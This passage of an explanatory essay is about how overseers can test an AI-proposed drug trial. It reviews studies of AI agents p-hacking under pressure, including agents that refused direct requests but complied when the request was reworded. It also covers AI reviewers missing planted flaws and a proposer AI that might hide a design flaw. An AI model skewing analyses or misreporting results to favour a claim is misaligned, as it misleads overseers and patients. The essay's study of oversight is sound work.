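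The approved analyses still contradicted one another, and in the election data they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election data and by 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that had been instructed to seek confirmation, compared with just over a fifth of the others, so the gap was smaller among approved runs than among all runs, but it remained. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

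The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, so it may have shared some of the analysts' blind spots, and all four models are now old. But biased analyses passed the audit even though the auditor had a complete record of every command, which is more than most reviewers of a medical trial get.

For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two AI coding agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Under ordinary instructions the agents' estimates were stable, and when asked outright for a significant result, the agents refused and called it misconduct. But when the researchers asked them to find an upper bound on the effect by trying alternative approaches and reporting the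 most significant one, both agents complied and wrote programs to search through the possible analyses. The estimates grew most in studies whose design left the most choices open.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested newer versions of the same two agents on a question that 73 human teams had already analysed, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran each agent twenty times under each set of instructions. Telling an agent that it was a researcher who believed the hypothesis had no detectable effect on its estimates or conclusions. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, though the spread of its estimates hardly changed. The number of runs in which Codex declared the hypothesis supported rose only from 3 to 5.

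In these studies, a stated belief mattered much less than an instruction to search. Asher and colleagues found bias in the estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues found it in the conclusion drawn from them. Part of the difference may come from what each team counted. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at every estimate a run produced, about 53 per run for Claude Code. A run can compute fifty unremarkable estimates and then base its conclusion on the three most favourable, and the spread of all fifty will show no sign of bias.

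The refusals also differ between the studies. Claude Code rejected a direct request in one and obeyed a fairly direct one in the other. The phrasing may explain this, since the instruction it obeyed asked for "analytically defensible" approaches, which resembles the respectable wording that both agents accepted in the earlier study. Codex's resistance is harder to explain, but it may be due to the newer model, the different prompt or the different data.

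The most important disagreement for the trial of X is about randomised data. Bertran and colleagues found their largest shift in a randomised trial, although a simple randomised trial should be fairly safe if bias grows with the number of open choices. They suspect the shift depended on the strength of the underlying effect. When a result is close to the threshold for significance, a small shift can move it across, as in the invented table above. The overseers shouldn't rely on the simplicity of their trial, because a drug with a modest effect may well produce a borderline result.

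Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mostly to missing decision rules. When told to find support, it more often wrote a plan that never stated what would count as support, and it declared support in at least ten of the twelve runs without such a rule. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because it declared support in 18 of the 20 runs overall, and so in at least six of the eight that did state a rule. A written rule is weak protection when an agent told to find a particular answer both writes the rule and applies it.

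An AI can also misread results that somebody else has analysed. Balani and Panda gave a model finished tables of statistics and varied only the tone of the request. When asked to be brutally critical, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses, but it never did so when the request was neutral. Sceptical specialists who ask an AI for harsh criticism of the trial of X can therefore expect a convincing case against it even if the trial is sound. When the tables contained a confound, the model handled it correctly in all 120 responses, whatever the tone. But those tables already showed that the effect disappeared after an adjustment for the confound, and the trial's results would contain no such sign of the fever rule.

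None of these experiments had a model defend its own claim. They show that models skew their analyses when a user pressures them, but a proposer that wanted X to succeed might do so without any pressure.

### Writing the plan before the data exist

The first remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated record of the predictions and analysis plan before the data exist. For X, the plan would specify the main outcome, the number of patients, the exclusions, the covariates and the statistical test. It would also state when X counts as effective, for example only if the X group has significantly fewer complications at the 1% level among all randomised patients. Under such a plan, only the first row of the table above would count as the result. The report could still include the other two rows as ideas for a later trial.

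A plan written in ordinary prose leaves more decisions open than its authors realise. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce a published study from a description of its methods, the agents matched only about 1% of its figures exactly. When given the original code, they matched all of them. Much of the difference came from small, unreported decisions about which people to include. The overseers should therefore register the analysis code along with the written plan.

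Bertran and colleagues suggest a way to find the gaps. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study, and their estimates clustered around that team's. The overseers could give the draft plan for X to a few dozen AI analysts, along with some old hospital records. If the analysts' results vary widely, the plan leaves an important choice open, and comparing their code will show which one.

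The overseers can also use old records to test the code against a known answer. They can divide past patients at random into a pretend X group and a pretend placebo group, run the registered code, and repeat this 1,000 times. The labels had no effect on anyone's treatment, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate should favour X about 50 times. If it favours X 90 times, something is wrong with the code. They can then delete 30% of the complications from the pretend X group to imitate a drug that works as claimed. With 2,100 patients, the code should detect the effect about 80% of the time. This procedure tests only the analysis, so it would miss the flaw in the fever rule, because X never lowered anyone's fever in the pretend trial.

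Without a test of this kind, a polished explanation is easy to mistake for evidence. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude a dataset of pure noise, and Claude supplied a plausible story for every spurious pattern it found. Searching through many analyses can also produce impressive numbers. In one demonstration, *p-hacking-skills* ran 1,000 defensible analyses of data with no effect, and the best had a p-value of 0.001. It then repeated the search on 200 other datasets with no effect and found a result at least as strong in 64% of them.

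Somebody also has to compare the final report with the plan. In all twenty ordinary runs in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code tested more models than its plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. Extra analyses do no harm if the report labels them as extra.

A registered report goes further than preregistration because a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data and promises to publish the study whatever the result. This removes much of the reason to look for a positive one. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, and the researchers may have doubted the original findings from the start, so the gap, though very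 large, isn't a pure measure of bias. Before the first patient enrols, the hospital system could likewise promise to publish the result about X, whether positive or negative.

### Deciding while the answer is hidden

No plan can cover everything that might happen in a trial. If a laboratory freezer fails and spoils a month of samples from one hospital, the analysts have to decide whether to drop that hospital, drop that month or estimate the missing results. If they already know that dropping the hospital would rescue X, they can't easily ignore that.

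Blind analysis deals with this by hiding the answer until the analysts have made every such decision. *Blind Analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes how physicists use the method and recommends it to other sciences. A computer may add a secret number to every measurement, or shuffle the labels showing which group each measurement belongs to. The analysts clean the data, argue about the freezer and finish their code on the altered data. Then they restore the real data, run the code once and publish whatever result it gives.

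For X, someone outside the team should shuffle the group labels patient by patient. If the groups were only renamed A and B, the analysts would see that A had fewer complications and could guess which group had taken X. The analysts also shouldn't have the temperature charts at this stage. X lowers fever, so anyone with the charts, and certainly a capable AI, could work out roughly who had taken it.

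### Running all the defensible analyses

The last remedy, used after the blind is lifted, is multiverse analysis, in which the overseers run all 243 analyses and report the whole range of results instead of arguing about which analysis is best. If nearly all of them show a fall of two to four percentage points, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If half show no fall, readers should know that the result depends on choices that reasonable people would make differently. With AI, running all the analyses takes little work. The Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* describes a tool built by Andrew Hall, one of Asher's co-authors, that lets readers change a study's design choices and see how the result might have differed.

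The range is harder to interpret. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) raises this problem and warns that nuance may get lost when an AI runs the exercise. The overseers can't treat 200 favourable analyses as 200 pieces of evidence, since they all use the same patients. They also can't simply count how many analyses favour each conclusion, because whoever draws up the list can pad it. Claude Code's output in the immigration study included a group of 18 identical models, mostly from repeated checks on a single preferred analysis. People other than the proposer should therefore write the list before the data are unblinded, and the registered analysis should still determine the conclusion.

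Agreement across analyses can also be misleading. Uri Simonsohn's *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust* (2016), on the blog Data Colada, points out that researchers can select the hypothesis instead of the analysis, for instance by looking through subgroups. If women over 70 happened to have fewer complications on X, almost any statistical model will find the difference, because it is there in the data. The fever rule would have the same effect on a larger scale, because all 243 analyses would start from the same incomplete record and favour X.

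### If the proposer writes the plan

The main objection to preregistration is that if the AI writes the plan, registering it preserves any bias the plan contains. Registration may even make matters worse, because readers tend to trust a preregistered trial and might be less likely to question the fever rule.

The objection is correct about the fever rule, but it doesn't apply to every kind of bias. An analyst who searches after the trial can exploit chance by finding exclusions that happen to make X look better in these patients. An AI that writes its plan beforehand can't do that, because nobody yet knows which patients will happen to do well. Even if it tested all 243 analyses on old hospital records and registered the most promising, that analysis would have only a 5% chance of a false positive in an otherwise fair trial of a useless drug. Testing on old records helps the AI only if it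 reveals something systematic, such as the effect of X on fever. Preregistration therefore limits the problem to flaws in the written plan, which others can inspect, but it doesn't make the plan fair.

The argument depends on the data not existing yet. Experiments on AI models often don't meet that condition, because a researcher can run the whole experiment privately, adjust it and only then register the version that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that extra runs cost so little that this can become routine and largely invisible. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) propose registering the plan for a model that hasn't come out yet, so that nobody can have tuned the experiment to it. Using surgical patients who haven't had their operations yet gives the same protection. If the AI proposed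 to test X on existing records, a registration date would prove very little.

The formula for the flaw probability shows how the two problems combine. This example assumes that a free choice of analysis would raise the false-positive rate of the stricter trial with 4,500 patients from 1% to 20%, and its power from 90% to 97%. The table gives the probability that X works after a positive result, if that probability was 5% before the trial.

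| | Analysis chosen after the data | Analysis fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw probability of 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Flaw probability of 1% | 20% | 70% |

The overseers need both to check the design and to fix the analysis in advance. Fixing the analysis alone brings them only to 30%, and checking the design alone brings them only to 20%.

| Problem in the trial of X | Does preregistration stop it? | What else would help |
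|---|---|---|
| Exclusions or covariates chosen to suit the result | Yes, if the plan includes the code | Blind analysis for unforeseen problems |
| A different main outcome in the final report | Yes, if someone compares the report with the plan | A registered report |
| Stopping as soon as the result looks good | Yes, if the plan fixes the number of patients or the rules for early looks | An independent committee |
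| Burying a negative result | Partly, because the public record shows that the trial existed | A promise to publish |
| A protein that X lowers directly | No | Counting the complication itself |
| The fever rule | No | Testing every patient |
| Hospitals where X works unusually well | No | Choosing hospitals at random |

The overseers can weaken the objection further by dividing the writing between the AI and other people. The AI states what it expects X to do and by how much. The sceptical specialists and a statistician with no stake in the dispute write the outcome definition, the analysis code and the rule for the verdict. As with the comparison group, the AI may object, and its objections and the replies go into the public record. If it insists on testing only feverish patients, it has to defend that choice in writing to people who are looking for a reason to reject it.

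## What reviewers find when they inspect a design

Suppose the specialists and the AI have settled their arguments over the plan, and the overseers send it to an outside reviewer, who reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong. How far this should lower f depends on how often the reviewer would have noticed a flaw if the plan had one. The overseers can't learn that from the review itself, but researchers have measured it for other reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers found.

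### Human reviewers and planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers with deliberately flawed papers for decades. In 1998, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript full of errors, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

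A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each major error in a paper has a 96% chance of noticing at least one if there are nine. But the fever rule might be the only error in the trial of X, and then 70% of such reviewers would miss it.

The *BMJ* reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a standard topic in courses on clinical trials, more often than any other error. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. Part of that gap arises because finding a serious error is a reason to reject. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors concerning a study's context. The flaw in the fever rule may be closer to that kind, because it depends on how X affects a fever.

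Reviewers are hard to improve. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, and it reports low confidence even in that difference. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that works on reforming peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training. KevinMD cites a 2007 analysis of 2,856 reviews in which neither seniority nor formal training in statistics or epidemiology significantly predicted a better review. In a separate experiment, 221 reviewers commented on an average of about two weaknesses in a test paper, and neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signed reports made a significant difference.

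These figures may be too pessimistic for the trial of X. A journal reviewer who has found three fatal errors has little reason to look for a fourth, and a hospital system could pay its reviewers to spend weeks on one protocol. None of these experiments measured how much that would help.

### AI reviewers and two versions of one plan

AI reviewers cost less and don't get tired. Ebadian and colleagues tested them on the kind of flaws that worry the overseers. They showed a model two plans for testing the same hypothesis, one taken from a published machine-learning paper and the other identical except for one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The flaws included confounds, unfair comparisons, mismatched measures (the fever rule would count as one), reliance on a theorem whose conditions no longer held (7.8%), and use of information that should have been off limits, such as the test answers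 (2.8%).

Each model saw every pair twice, with the plans in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the sound plan both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to judge. Older models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in about 66% of single presentations but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

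The models' written reasoning suggests that they often noticed the flaw but failed to act on it. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders in which it read the plans, its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw 92% of the time. One model called excluding certain failures a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

When models chose the flawed plan, they tended to give reasons that would also excuse the fever rule. Some preferred a plan because it followed common practice in the field. Some took extra detail, or open disclosure of a questionable step, as a sign of rigour. Others repeated the flawed plan's own justification as if it were evidence. The fever rule is also common practice in hospitals, it is specific, the protocol states it openly, and the AI has a good explanation for it.

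Ebadian and colleagues then tried to help two models, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 896 of the harder pairs. Telling the models that one of the plans contained a deliberate flaw improved their accuracy, and naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. Giving them separate critiques of each plan, sorted by seriousness, also helped, without any warning that someone had altered one of the plans. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers had selected pairs that at least one of three models, including these two, had already got wrong, and a second attempt at such pairs would tend to go better anyway. But that can't explain why naming the type of flaw worked better than a general warning.

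The overseers of the trial of X have only one plan and no sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each plan separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores of sound and flawed plans follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of sound plans would catch only about 28% of flawed ones, roughly the same share as the *BMJ* reviewers found.

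Some features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they are. The researchers removed pairs that several models found easy, and human experts who checked a sample judged that only about 86% of the planted flaws were both real and serious. Before they learned which plan was flawed, the experts themselves chose the sound one in only 123 of 210 pairs, even though the differences were highlighted. The sample favoured pairs that the best models had failed, so this result isn't a fair measure of human ability. Ebadian and colleagues still think their scores are optimistic for real oversight, where a plan may have several interacting flaws.

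### AI reviewers and whole papers

Reviewers do better when an error contradicts something else on the page. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in fifteen astrophysics and fifteen machine-learning papers. The errors included typos, changed decimals, percentages that added up to more than 100, faulty equations and misreported citations. Skepthical, a system the researchers built to look up references and recalculate results, had the highest detection rate on the astrophysics papers, at 71%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest on the machine-learning papers, at 81%. When given only a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

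Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments from their test because those rarely have a clear right answer. The fever rule would also fall outside the test, because it contradicts nothing in the protocol and no recalculation would expose it.

On papers with no planted errors, fewer than 10% of most AI reviewers' objections were clearly false. That figure is the share of objections that were wrong, and it doesn't measure how many sound papers drew an objection. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the fifteen unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of them were clearly false. An AI reviewer will therefore almost never return a review with no objections. It is more likely to list the fever rule as a minor concern, fifth out of seven, and the overseers may treat it as minor too.

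In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted more serious errors in machine-learning papers. They made 713 altered versions, each with an error that undermined a central claim, and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain it. GPT-5 included the right passage in its first three guesses for 19.2% of the versions, and in its first ten for 39.1%. At ten guesses per version, a person would have to check about 26 passages for every planted error found. All five models are now well behind the best, so the low scores are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of current AI reviewers' ability.

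| Study | What the reviewer sees | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | A paper with nine major errors | Mentioning an error | About 30% of errors (average reviewer) |
| Ebadian and colleagues | A sound plan beside a flawed one | Choosing the sound plan in both orders | About 78–80% (guessing: 25%) |
| Ebadian and colleagues | One plan at a time | Scoring the sound plan higher | 68.8% (guessing: 50%) |
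| Zubeldia and colleagues | A paper with up to four planted errors | Mentioning an error | 71% and 81% of errors |
| Xi and colleagues | A paper with one planted error | Listing the right passage among ten | 39.1% of altered versions |

Judging one plan at a time is the task closest to the overseers' own. The 81% figure, which looks like the strongest support for AI review, comes from a test that left out design flaws.

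### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

Unlike the people in these experiments, the overseers of the trial of X have special reason to trust the work they inspect, because the AI has outperformed specialists for years. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who had to judge answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right.

In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all its answers. The chance of a bonus had no significant effect.

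Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants did, and were right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better, and the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate.

In the main experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. This could easily happen with X. A reviewer who looks into the fever rule will find many hospitals that test only feverish patients, and may become more certain that the rule is sound without learning anything about how X affects it.

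In an earlier study with more encouraging results, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it offers less protection as models improve. The researchers add that they tested only simple methods, and that their results are limited evidence about more elaborate forms of oversight.

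The specialists who oppose X gave the claim a 5% chance. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, could lead them to see a fatal flaw in any trial that might prove them wrong, so their objections need checking as much as the other reviewers' approval does.

### What a clean review is worth

Reviewers nearly always object to something, so the overseers first have to decide what counts as a clean review. For the trial of X, it could mean that the reviewer found no flaw likely to produce a positive result even if X were useless.

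Suppose 20% of plans contain such a flaw, and a reviewer catches 30% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 200 are flawed, and the reviewer objects to 60 of them and passes 140. Of the 800 sound plans, the reviewer objects to 80 and passes 720. A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 16%, because 140 of the 860 plans that pass are flawed. An objection raises it to about 43%, because 60 of the 140 plans the reviewer objects to are flawed.

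Five reviewers who make their mistakes independently are much more useful. All five would pass a flawed plan about 17% of the time (0.7^5) and a sound plan about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If all five find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 7%.

But five pharmacologists with similar training will tend to miss similar flaws, and five AI models may too. Suppose that 60% of flaws are invisible to all of them, and that each reviewer catches three quarters of the rest. Each still catches 30% of flaws, as before. Together they will catch nearly every flaw they can see but still pass 60% of the flawed plans. If they also raise the same false alarms, five clean reviews lower the chance of a flaw only to 14%, which is barely lower than after one clean review.

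The table applies the same calculation to the starting value of 10% for f and to a positive result in the stricter trial with 4,500 patients. Every reviewer in the table wrongly flags 10% of sound plans.

| Reviews, all of them clean | Chance of a flaw, if it was 20% | f, if it was 10% | Probability that X works after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| One reviewer who catches 30% of flaws | 16% | 8% | 35% |
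| Five such reviewers with a shared blind spot | 14% | 7% | 38% |
| Five such reviewers who err independently | 7% | 3% | 54% |
| One reviewer who catches 90% of flaws | 3% | 1% | 68% |

A single reviewer who caught 90% of flaws would catch more than five independent reviewers who each caught 30%. No reviewer in these studies came close to 90% when judging a single design, so the overseers have good reason to change how they ask for reviews before adding more reviewers.

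### Getting more out of a review

One improvement is to ask reviewers for a specific flaw instead of a general opinion, which has worked well in tests on AI reviewers. Ebadian and colleagues found gains from this approach, and Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in thirteen papers when asked simply to review them, but did better when asked to look for errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI agent, detailed instructions on what to check instead of a one-sentence request, its detection rate rose from 29% to 61% on the astrophysics papers and from 34% to 73% on the machine-learning papers.

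The evidence for human reviewers is weaker. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, found little sign that checklists help. Adding a reviewer with statistical expertise seemed to improve the final papers, but only two trials tested this, both at the same journal. A statistician might still miss the fever rule, because spotting it requires some knowledge of pharmacology.

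The overseers can't honestly tell a reviewer that the plan for X contains a flaw, but they can ask, "Suppose this trial favours X and we later learn that X is useless. Which sentence of the protocol was most likely to blame?" They can repeat the question for the choice of patients, the comparison, the measurement and the analysis. None of these studies tested that wording, and it would probably produce more false objections. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions increased the share of false objections from all three models Zubeldia and colleagues tried.

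Reviewers can also find more errors when they run checks as well as read. With the same detailed instructions, Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could only read them, and 91% when it could also run code. For mathematical errors, the rate rose from 55% to 71%. There was no clear gain on the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer calculations to check.

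Reviewers may skip an optional check. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited, but it never did. Skepthical was required to read them, and it caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. On the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already, this requirement gave Skepthical no advantage.

For X, the most useful check would be to test the fever rule on surgical patients who already take the drug. Suppose half of the 10% flaw probability comes from faults in how the trial detects complications. If the rule passes a thorough test, f falls to about 5%. A positive trial result would then raise the probability that X works to about 43%, compared with 35% after one clean review of the whole protocol.

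Reviewers should also finish before anyone knows the result, though the support for this is indirect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for method. Both groups saw a result, so the experiment didn't test reviewing without one, but it suggests that a success for X would make its flaws harder to see.

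None of these studies tested hiding the AI's justification from reviewers, but the idea is reasonable because some models repeated a flawed plan's own explanation, and some participants moved towards the answer of a model they trusted. Without the justification, reviewers may object to choices that the AI had good reasons for. To limit this, the overseers can have reviewers write down their objections first, then show them the AI's reasons and ask which objections they would withdraw, and why. Hiding only the fact that an AI wrote the plan would probably help less, because concealing authors' names didn't help human reviewers find errors.

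Models are better at comparing two plans than at judging one alone, so the overseers can also create a comparison. For each rule, they write the obvious alternative, such as testing every patient, and ask a model which version is sounder. They should ask again with the order reversed and look more closely if the answer changes. This borrows the method of Ebadian and colleagues, but its accuracy is untested on a plan whose flaws nobody knows.

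The overseers can measure how well any method they choose works for their own reviewers. Someone outside the dispute takes forty old trial protocols, plants one flaw in each of twenty, and mixes all forty in with the reviewers' ordinary work. A reviewer who catches six of the twenty flaws has an estimated detection rate of 30%, though the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The estimate also applies only to flaws that the person who planted them could think of, and a more capable AI may leave flaws that nobody on the hospital's staff would know how to plant.

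## Independent redesign and replication

Reviewers can object only to flaws they recognise. A second experiment can expose a flaw nobody has thought of, because the two results will differ, but only if it doesn't share the flaw. After a positive trial, the overseers therefore have to decide whether to repeat the AI's design or commission a new one.

### Why repeating the trial adds so little

Suppose the stricter trial with 4,500 patients favours X. If f is 10%, the probability that X works is then about 30%. A successful direct replication, which runs the same design again on new patients, would barely change that probability. Among the thousand claims imagined earlier, the first round of trials favoured about 45 true claims, 9 false ones by chance and 95 false ones because their trials were flawed. In a second round, almost all of the 9 favoured by chance would fail. But the 95 with flawed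 trials would succeed again, because the staff would follow the same protocol. About 41 true claims would succeed twice, so true claims would still make up only about 30% of the successes.

The Bayes factor for two positive results from one design is:

Bayes factor = (f + 0.9²(1 − f)) / (f + 0.01²(1 − f))

At f = 10%, this comes to 8.3, the same as for a single trial. The second trial squares the chance of a lucky result, which was already small, and leaves f unchanged. The limit of 1/f still applies, so no number of successes can raise the probability above 34%.

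Suppose another team designs its own trial, which also has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, but for unrelated reasons. Each positive result multiplies the odds that X works by 8.3, so two multiply them by about 70 and raise the probability to 79%. Only about 11 of the 104 false claims that passed the first trial would pass the second.

Two designs will rarely be completely independent. If half of each design's flaw probability comes from something both teams rely on, such as ward records that miss complications in patients on X, about 51 false claims would pass both trials, and the probability that X works would be about 45%.

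| Evidence, all of it positive | Probability that X works |
|---|---|
| The AI's trial | 30% |
| The AI's trial, run twice | 30% |
| The AI's trial and a new design that shares half of the flaw probability | 45% |
| The AI's trial and an unrelated design with a flaw probability of 30% | 57% |
| The AI's trial and an unrelated design with a flaw probability of 10% | 79% |
| The AI's trial and two unrelated designs with a flaw probability of 10% each | 97% |

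A somewhat careless design that shares nothing with the AI's design is worth more than a careful one that shares half of its risk, so independence may matter more than skill when the overseers choose who designs the second test.

Direct replication is still useful when the doubt is about what happened in the first trial rather than about its protocol. New staff at new hospitals are unlikely to repeat a pharmacy's mix-up. Replication is also more useful for the proposer's original plan, which has a 5% false-positive rate, because luck alone would produce about 43 of that plan's false positives in a thousand claims.

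### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Physicists faced this problem in 2011, when the OPERA experiment appeared to show that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travel faster than light. CERN, near Geneva, sent the neutrinos 730 km through the ground to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 58 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have, with a stated uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, and the team had spent months looking for an instrumental error without finding one.

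The team asked other physicists to look for a mistake and ran the measurement again that autumn. In the first run, each pulse of the beam had lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team had to work out statistically when the neutrinos had left. For the second run, CERN sent pulses three nanoseconds long, which fixed each departure time almost exactly. The detector caught about 20 neutrinos, which also arrived early. This ruled out one possible error in the departure times but could not rule out an error in the arrival times, because the detector still used the same clock and cables.

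In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), Adam, Agafonova and colleagues explain that a badly connected optical cable had weakened the time signal on its way to the detector's main clock. The clock therefore registered the signal about 73 nanoseconds late, which made the neutrinos look early. The clock also ran slightly fast, which partly hid the first fault. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the margin of error.

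To find out how long the cable had been loose, the physicists compared their detector's recorded times with those from LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. Some cosmic-ray particles cross both detectors, so the difference between the two times should stay constant. It jumped around August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. The fault had therefore affected both runs throughout.

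Another Gran Sasso experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) report seven detections in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*. On average, the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. These seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because their arrival times had not passed through OPERA's faulty connection.

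ICARUS's timing was only partly independent, although CERN described it as independent. ICARUS used the same beam, departure records and satellite link between the two laboratories' clocks as OPERA. It had its own detector and electronics, and its team had measured the delay in its own cable. If the fault had been in the satellite link, ICARUS would probably have found early neutrinos too, and the physicists might have taken that as confirmation.

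OPERA's physicists announced in February 2012 that they suspected the cable, a month before ICARUS published, so they did not need the second experiment to find the fault. But ICARUS's result gave everyone else a reason to believe their explanation. In May 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA with its timing system repaired, timed a new set of neutrinos, and all four measurements agreed with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time.

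### When many teams design the same test

Results can differ widely even without an accident like a loose cable, when every team does what it intended. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, gave up to 13 teams of researchers the same five questions from psychology. One was whether people trust negotiators who open with an extreme offer more, less or the same as those who open with a moderate one. The teams produced 64 designs without seeing one another's designs or knowing what earlier studies had found. Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned about 7,500 people among the designs.

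For four of the five questions, different designs found statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even on the question with the narrowest range, the effects ran from 0.37 standard deviations one way to 0.26 the other. Leaving out the 18 designs that outside scientists rated least informative made little difference, so poor designs don't seem to explain the disagreement. No team consistently produced larger effects than the others.

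Landy and colleagues then ran all 64 designs again on about 7,500 new people. The first and second results had a correlation of 0.92 across the designs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The second round did correct some chance findings, since 13 of the 44 significant results were no longer significant. But each design generally produced similar results both times, even when other designs for the same question produced different ones. A researcher who had seen only one design, run twice, would have had good reason to trust the result and no way of knowing that another reasonable design gave the opposite result.

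The outside scientists could partly predict which designs would show larger effects, even among designs for the same question. This makes it more plausible that a capable proposer could choose a favourable design, though predicting the size of an effect is different from recognising a misleading design.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues used more designs to study a single question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. They chose 50 of 95 submitted designs at random and ran the 45 that the teams finished, with about 400 people in each. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival. The researchers could then count the lies. In another, people competed at a dull task and then decided how much of a small sum to give to charity.

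Averaged over all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. At the 5% level, the effect was significantly harmful in eight designs, significantly beneficial in two and not significant in the other 35. After accounting for chance, Huber and colleagues found that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. The teams had rated the quality of one another's designs before seeing any data, but the ratings explained almost none of this variation.

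If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three designs in ten would show an effect in the wrong direction, even with unlimited participants. Someone who drafted ten such designs would have a 97% chance of including at least one of these. Researchers would need about thirty designs to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, however many people took part in each design.

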